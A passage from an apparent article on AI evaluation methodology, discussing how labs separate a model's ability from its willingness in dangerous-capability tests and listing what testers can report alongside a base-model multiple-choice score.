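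Reporting was incomplete even among the three that described their methods. OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions and special prompting in its document on GPT-5 but didn't specify which tests used them, as the Future of Life Institute points out. None of the techniques in the comparison involves testing a base model.

More recent documents separate ability from willingness more clearly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version performed well below the necessary level, and the fully trained model refused. Only the first result is evidence about ability, since a model can refuse a task whether or not it is able to do it. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of its later Mythos 5.1 in this way.

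In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026), the reasoning effort depends on what is being tested. OpenAI measured dangerous abilities at the highest effort, to find an upper bound, and safety behaviour, such as declining to produce banned content, at the lowest, which reflects how most people use the model.

### What to report with a base-model score

A bare accuracy figure doesn't let a reader choose between the explanations for it. Testers can make a base-model score interpretable by reporting:

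- the exact model or checkpoint, and any instructions, quiz questions or worked answers known to be in its training data
- the number of questions and options, how evenly the right answers are spread over the letters, and the range of scores that guessing would produce
- the full prompt, including solved examples, labels and any chat template
- how they scored the answers, with the normalisation formula for cloze scoring, or the stop string and extraction rule for written answers
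- how often the model chose each letter, and how often it kept the same option after they moved it
- its score on a control with the answer in the prompt, and on the real questions by at least one other route
- how many setups they tried, and whether they chose among them using separate questions
- for any comparison with a tuned model, both models' scores on the same prompt as well as on their own
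- any tuning before the test, with its data and a check that it didn't teach the facts being tested

A tester can report most of this in a few lines. For the invented model that couldn't use letters, the report might read: "27% on 400 four-option questions with five solved examples (guessing gives 21% to 29%); chose A on 78%; 28% on the colour task; 55% by cloze scoring, per character." A reader who saw only the 27% would probably conclude that the model knew no geology. With the full report, the reader can see that the model favours the right answer on about half of the questions but can't select it by letter.
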